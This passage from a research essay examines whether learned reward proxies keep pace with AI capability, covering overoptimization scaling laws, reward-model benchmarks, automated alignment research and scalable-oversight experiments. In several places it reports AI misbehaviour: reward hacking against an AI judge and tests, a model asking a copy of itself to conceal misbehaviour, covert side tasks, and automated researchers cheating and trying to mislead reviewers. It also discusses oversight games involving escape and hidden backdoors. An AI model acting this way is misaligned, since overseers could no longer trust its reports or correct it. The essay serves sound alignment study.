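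Such an experiment also needs a measure of the true objective that doesn't depend on the proxy, and few studies of language models have one. Wahi describes a system that was given revised instructions and began copying vocabulary associated with approval from an automated judge. The judge's approval rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80%. The system's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed, but only a separate measure could show this. ImpossibleBench avoids the problem by using tests that conflict with the instructions, so that every pass is a violation. It shows what models do in such conflicts, but not how often the conflicts occur in ordinary work or how much worse the resulting software is.

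METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol likewise depends on detecting the cheating. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for known cheating in ImpossibleBench. The models caught 86–89% of it in the puzzles but only 42–65% in the more complex software tasks. In some missed cases, an agent had justified its change as keeping the software compatible with older versions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. METR notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Mythos 5.1 is one of the best models Anthropic has tested at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this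 as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

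## Do learned value models improve faster than capability?

Marks hoped that learned proxies would become accurate quickly enough to stay within a shrinking error margin. Experiments on reward models test this more cleanly than comparisons between commercial models, whose proxies change with each generation. Researchers can vary the data a reward model learns from, then measure how hard a system can optimize it before performance on the true objective gets worse.

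### A fixed model in place of people

Asking people to judge every answer in such an experiment would cost too much, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimized a language model against each of these proxies and tracked the gold score.

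The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two formulas fit the curves:

gain from best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gain from reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 sampled answers, and it then predicted their results for up to 60,000.

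In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at α²/4β, when d is α/2β. Halving β doubles the maximum gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Larger reward models had lower values of β, so a system could optimize them further before the gain peaked. But the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters produced about the same improvement.

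More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that point all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a substantial gain, but training on the same comparisons four times brought none.

The result most relevant to Marks's argument comes from Gao and colleagues' comparison of two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The fivefold increase in size therefore didn't make the proxy fail sooner, unlike in several of Pan and colleagues' simulators. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend,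 and Gao and colleagues warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They expect their formulas may not hold for models that are.

The downturn also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons.

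### The square-root-logarithmic law

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model and test it. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and lets the optimized policy move at most K nats from the base policy. Each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to any given prompt. The expected gain in true reward then satisfies

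gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The K term reflects how selective the policy can be. Moving K nats from the base policy is roughly equivalent to picking the best of e^K random responses, and the best of that many normal draws lies about σ√(2K) above the average. The other term depends on how much the developer knows, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so even a developer who used the data perfectly could do no better than choose the best of those 2pM.

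The table gives the limit for the smallest and largest datasets that Aouad and colleagues tested, assuming for simplicity that every response suits every prompt (p = 1).

| Comparisons (M) | Pressure beyond which the bound stops rising | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.8 standard deviations |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2 standard deviations |

Five hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

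Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get within a constant factor of this bound. In their construction, the developer picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair to get their complete ranking. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. Random mistakes in the comparisons don't change the form of the law, because each response is compared with many others and the mistakes average out.

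Their experiment resembles the one from 2022 but uses newer and larger models. The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired the responses, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they then drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

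This peak grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a formula in √M and 57.1% for one in M. It also fit well for larger proxies and when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though with the noisy labels it explained only about 95% to 96% of the variation.

A formula in log M, without the square root, fits almost as well, at 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy learns from noisy labels. The fits are close because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They differ more beyond that range. Another 500-fold increase in data would add as much gain as the first one under log M, but about three quarters as much under its square root. Under either formula, the benefit of extra data grows very slowly.

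### How much data keeps pace with selection

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM). They don't express this as a number of sampled answers, but we can infer it from the bound. A 500-fold increase in data raises log(1 + 2pM) by at most log 500, so it adds at most about 6.2 nats of useful pressure. Best-of-n applies about log n − 1 nats when n is large, so data must grow at least in proportion to n to keep all of that pressure useful. In the paper's construction, useful pressure grows with log √M instead, so data must grow with the square of n.

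| Increase in n | Added pressure | Smallest increase in data the bound allows | Increase in data in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 nats | 10 times | 100 times |
| 100 times | 4.6 nats | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 500 times | 6.2 nats | 500 times | 250,000 times |

To draw 500 times as many answers, a developer who starts with 300,000 comparisons would need at least 150 million comparisons, and 75 billion in the construction. Sampling the extra answers by computer is far easier than having people judge the extra pairs.

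The squared figure comes from comparing every pair. A developer could make fewer comparisons by choosing each one based on earlier results. Ranking 1,000 responses by comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, while an efficient sorting method takes about 10,000 if the judgements are reliable. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

A developer who falls behind on data doesn't necessarily do harm, because the bound limits how much true reward can rise but doesn't show that it will fall. In the paper's model, the ideal proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing that proxy harder can't lower the expected true reward, though it stops helping once the information in the data is used up. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that fall short of this ideal, for example by scoring unfamiliar responses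 higher than the evidence justifies.

### What independent rewards leave out

The theory and the experiment agree less closely than the fits suggest. If rewards are independent, a developer learns nothing from comparisons about responses outside the dataset, so the gain on those responses is zero. But all 128 test prompts in the experiment were new, and the proxies still improved the answers to them.

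Aouad and colleagues used each response in only one comparison, which creates a second discrepancy. If rewards were independent, such data would show only that each winner beat its partner. The winner of a random pair is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so no amount of this data could raise the gain above that.

The growth in the experiment must therefore come from generalization. The proxies learned what good answers have in common and applied it to answers they hadn't seen. Aouad and colleagues represent this only through p, which they describe as a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another. Their analysis, like the information bound from Marklund and colleagues, assumes independence. This removes the relations among valued things that Marks relies on, so the data requirements in the table are for a learner that can't use those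 relations.

The measured curve is still evidence that real reward models improve slowly with more data, even when they can generalize. It may also make them look better than they are. Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer without access to the true objective couldn't do. They also didn't train any policies. Besides best-of-n, they tested an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights the same 8,192 responses, so the system never produced anything the base policy wouldn't. And the gold model is itself a neural network, which may be easier for a smaller network to imitate than a person would be.

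### Reward-model benchmarks

Researchers usually track progress in reward models with benchmarks. RewardBench, the first widely used one, gives a reward model a prompt with a better and a worse answer and counts how often the better answer gets the higher score. A later benchmark, RM-Bench, combines planted errors with superficial polish. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a reward model therefore does well only if it scores substance above style.

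*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by offering one good answer and three bad ones, mostly to new questions from real users. Guessing therefore scores about 25%, down from 50%. The table shows some of the results. A "judge" is a general language model asked to pick or rate answers.

| Model | Average score | Score on following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
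| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 61.9 |
| INF-ORM (70 billion parameters) | 76.5 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5 | 41.9 |
| Skywork-Reward, first version (8 billion parameters) | 73.1 | 42.5 |

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives INF-ORM's score on the first RewardBench as 95.0. Its lower score here suggests that the old benchmark had become too easy to reveal the remaining errors. Leaked questions may also have inflated some early scores. Skywork's developers later found and removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

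These scores don't show whether value learning is keeping up with capability, because the two measures have no common scale. Between the two Skywork models, which have the same size and underlying language model, the error rate fell from about 27% to 16%. METR's time horizon, a measure of capability, roughly doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit, and nobody knows how much accuracy a doubling of the time horizon requires.

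Benchmark accuracy is also an average over a fixed set of answers, but the error margin depends on the answers an optimizer finds. A stronger system produces answers that are not in the benchmark.

Benchmark scores may still predict results with today's systems. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with how well a reward model works in best-of-n selection. The scores were less informative for reinforcement learning, because a reward model could do much worse if it and the language model came from different model families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can learn individual users' preferences, found weaker correlations. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, and two alternative benchmarks did worse.

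Gao and colleagues' measurements suggest that nats would be a better unit. One could measure a proxy's quality by the number of nats of optimization at which the true objective peaks, and compare that with the number of nats developers actually apply. Marks's two lines could then be plotted on the same axis, at least for one optimization method and one base policy. The chart would still miss the states that only a more capable system can reach, and nobody has published one for successive generations of commercial models.

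### Reasons to expect faster learning

The slow growth with M reflects the benefit of extra comparisons when the learner stays the same. Marks hoped that the learner would improve as well. A model trained on much of what people have written already has concepts such as honesty or rudeness, so a developer only has to indicate which of them matter. The scores of general models used as judges support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored a specialized 70-billion-parameter reward model simply by following instructions. More capable models also seem less prone to crude shortcuts. In the direct preference training experiments, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as answer length.

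Developers can also collect new comparisons as the system changes, to cover the answers it has recently started to give. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by

βd log k

With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four stages add 1.4 to the score and sixteen add 2.8. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every stage and that distances add across stages. Gao and colleagues didn't run the experiment, and they expect the calculation to fail when the stages become very short. In the formula, updating helps most when β is large, which is also when a fixed proxy fails soonest, so a fixed proxy may be a pessimistic model of practice.

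AI systems can also make the judgements, so people's time no longer limits the number of comparisons. But Wang and colleagues point out that a reward signal from an AI judge reflects the judge's blind spots, and the system in training can learn to exploit them. They also argue that when judge and system adapt to each other over many rounds, they may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. A million comparisons from one judge could then be much less informative than a million independent ones.

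### Automated alignment research

If AI systems could do alignment research themselves, progress on proxies would speed up almost automatically as capability grew. The most direct test so far comes from Anthropic, where Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery and reward hacking, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and saw its scores on several safety benchmarks before trying again. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

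For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers tried on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large still worked. They also mostly worked in Petri, an automated audit in which a language model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

Two features of the design fit Marks's claim that fuller proxies are harder to exploit. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, because improvements didn't generalize when an agent optimized only one. The overall score was also a geometric mean, so gains on some benchmarks couldn't make up for no improvement on another. Improvements of 80%, 80% and 0% average 53%, but their geometric mean is zero.

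Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours and one attempt, and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

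In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable and hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for other models have used from 300,000 to more than a million comparisons. If a few thousand examples are enough, the model probably already understood most of the behavior they were meant to teach.

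The 65% score calls for some caution because Sonnet 5 had been optimizing performance on the same kind of audit. The early version had also received some alignment training before the experiment. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive prolonged reinforcement learning on other tasks, when a capable system would have the most opportunity to exploit its proxies.

They also describe how alignment could keep improving and still fall behind capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short and had a clear score. Some alignment failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them. Failures that nobody has noticed yet have no benchmark to optimize. Feedback about capability is easier to obtain, so capability may improve faster.

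### Judgement as a bottleneck

Every method so far depends on someone recognizing a good result. People can be wrong about whether a result is good, unlike Gao and colleagues' gold model, whose score defines the true objective. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. In their terms, this is a second gap, between what people approve and what they want, and neither their formulas nor the law in M and K includes it.

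People might judge such cases better with help from AI systems they trust. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one in four games. They measured ability with chess-style Elo ratings, under which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. They took each model's general ability rating from a public ranking of chatbots by users' votes, and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent in each game.

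They then estimated the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. They allowed oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next, and every stage has to succeed.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
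| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. The estimate for debate is barely above chance, even though it is much higher than the others, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters didn't mislead the judge more often, presumably because each faced an equally capable opponent.

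In three of the four games, general ability improved overseers more than it improved their opponents, so oversight could become easier if both sides advance together. Suppose an overseer wins 10% of the time, and that 100 points of general ability add 100 points to an overseer's rating in the game but only 50 to an opponent's. If both gain 400 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning rises to about 26%. If only the opponent gains 400 points, it falls to about 3%. Human judges are in the second situation because their ability stays roughly constant. In Backdoor Code, opponents benefited more than overseers, so an overseer would lose ground even if its general ability kept pace with its opponent's.

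These figures are rough guides. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a system with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently. The hidden flaws were also simpler than real ones, and the estimates extend straight lines beyond the models tested. Chen and colleagues' experiment with Sonnet 5 involved a much smaller capability gap. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. The experiment's success is therefore weak evidence about how oversight would work across a wide gap.

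### Knowing human values and optimizing them

A model can understand accurately what people want and still pursue something else. Marks's argument concerns the objective that a system optimizes, so better knowledge helps only if it becomes part of that objective. In Jenner and Treutlein's example of sensor tampering, a system could predict that people would object if they knew, and tamper anyway because the proxy rewards it.

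Chen and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. Their rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour, and about three quarters of the methods trained the target model on data it had written. The small models could evidently produce acceptable answers before training, and training made them do so more reliably. One of the ten problems was deception in the strict sense, where a model states something it otherwise treats as false.

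The automated researchers sometimes broke rules that they understood. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. One agent planned how to defend a banned technique as something more general, which it would have had no reason to do if it had misunderstood the rule. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, though they note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

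A developer can try to turn a model's knowledge into a proxy objective by asking the model to grade answers. Gemini and Claude performed well as judges when used this way. But the grader then comes under the same optimization pressure as any other reward model.

General knowledge of people also includes what they will approve, even when they are mistaken. A more capable model may therefore provide better proxies and be better at finding their errors. Developers can tell which effect is stronger only where they can check the result independently.
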